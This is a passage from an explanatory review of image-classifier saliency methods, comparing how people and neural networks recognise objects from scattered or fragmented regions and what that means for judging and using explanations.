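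### Whether scatter makes recognition harder

At equal area, the regions based on eye movements covered much of the same content as those drawn by people, but often consisted of separate blobs. People's error rates were almost the same with both, 7.7% and 7.8% overall, while the network did much worse with the eye-movement regions. Müller and colleagues suspect that the fragmentation and the many sharp edges hurt the network's performance, though they didn't test this separately.

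Müller and colleagues describe a 2021 crowdsourcing study by Lu and colleagues in which people classified masked images more accurately when the saliency method highlighted connected regions than when it highlighted scattered pixels. The methods also highlighted different parts of the images, so scatter may not be the only reason for the difference. The ranking of methods by people's accuracy didn't match the rankings from automated faithfulness scores, which often disagree with each other too.

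The clearest evidence that people can recognise objects from scattered parts comes from drawings broken into fragments. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people in a laboratory on everyday objects from 12 categories. They replaced each object's outline with separate fragments, showing between 12% and 100% of the most that could fit without overlapping. Half the participants saw short lines that followed the outline, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second.

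People named half of the objects correctly when shown 35% of the fragments; guessing would give 8%. Each doubling of the number of fragments raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. They did much better with lines than with dots. The amount and arrangement of the fragments therefore have separate effects, and fragments that point along an outline help people connect it across the gaps.

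Networks gained much less from additional fragments. Without extra training, most did little better than guessing, and each doubling of the number of fragments added only about 3 points. Networks given a new final layer trained on 120 fragmented images gained about 6 points per doubling. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without extra training.

The amount of training data explained most of the variation in accuracy across 1,038 networks, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.33 for the computation used per image. The networks that approached human accuracy were trained on about 5 billion images. Networks with more training data also benefited more from seeing lines instead of dots, as people do. Difficulty with fragments is therefore not an inherent limit of neural networks, and older results on small networks may exaggerate it.

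Unlike most saliency maps, these fragments sample the whole outline of an object on a plain background. Fifty scattered pixels from a network's search may not follow any outline. None of these studies isolated the effect of scatter, which would require showing people the same number of pixels from the same parts of an object, once in a few large pieces and once in many small ones.

### What an unrecognisable region costs the user

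If a person can't recognise the object from a highlighted region, that is not evidence that the region is unfaithful. Carter and colleagues point out that if a network relies on patterns that look like nonsense to people, a faithful method should highlight those patterns. A method that favours recognisable shapes, for instance by penalising scattered masks, could make such a network seem to rely on more sensible features than it does.

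Recognition also does not prove that a region is faithful. The people who outlined the lighthouses knew nothing about the ResNet-152. Their outlines were easy for others to recognise, and the network gave the correct class a higher probability on them (0.084 on average) than on the regions from XRAI (0.057) or Grad-CAM (0.020). A method that always outlined the main object would therefore do well in tests with people and fairly well in tests with the network, without containing any information about how the network works.

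When the network sees the whole image, it may rely on evidence other than the 51 pixels, as with any small sufficient region. This is a better reason to question them than their appearance. Running the same search for wrong labels, as Gupta and colleagues did with their masks, would show whether the search can find 51 sufficient pixels for almost any class.

Even a faithful region is less useful if nobody can tell what it shows. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appear in photographs when a dermatologist already suspects cancer. A doctor can identify this mistake immediately if the ruler is highlighted, but can't tell from 25 scattered pixels what the evidence is, whether it makes medical sense or whether it will be present in photographs from another hospital. Müller and colleagues also note, citing earlier research, that people can come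 to distrust an accurate classifier when its explanations make no sense to them.

Showing the region on top of the whole photograph reduces this problem. Users can then see that the highlighted pixels are in the sky and not on the traffic light, even if they can't identify the pattern. They also no longer need the explanation to recognise the object. Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which heatmaps didn't improve people's classification of fully visible images, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. Recognition from parts alone therefore measures the information in a region, not how much the region helps someone who can see the whole picture.

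When people can't recognise the object in a region, they can't rely on the region's small size as a sign of a mistake either. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones, for each of their three networks. But Kelly and colleagues, who used ReX on ImageNet, found slightly larger regions for misclassified images.

Changing the classifier can also make its sufficient regions larger. Carter and colleagues trained networks with a random 20% of the pixels missing from each image, and also averaged the outputs of several networks. Both changes increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Training with missing pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1 to 3 percentage points but raised it by about 5 to 6 points on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. Carter and colleagues expect larger regions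 to make more sense to people, but didn't repeat the volunteer test on these networks.
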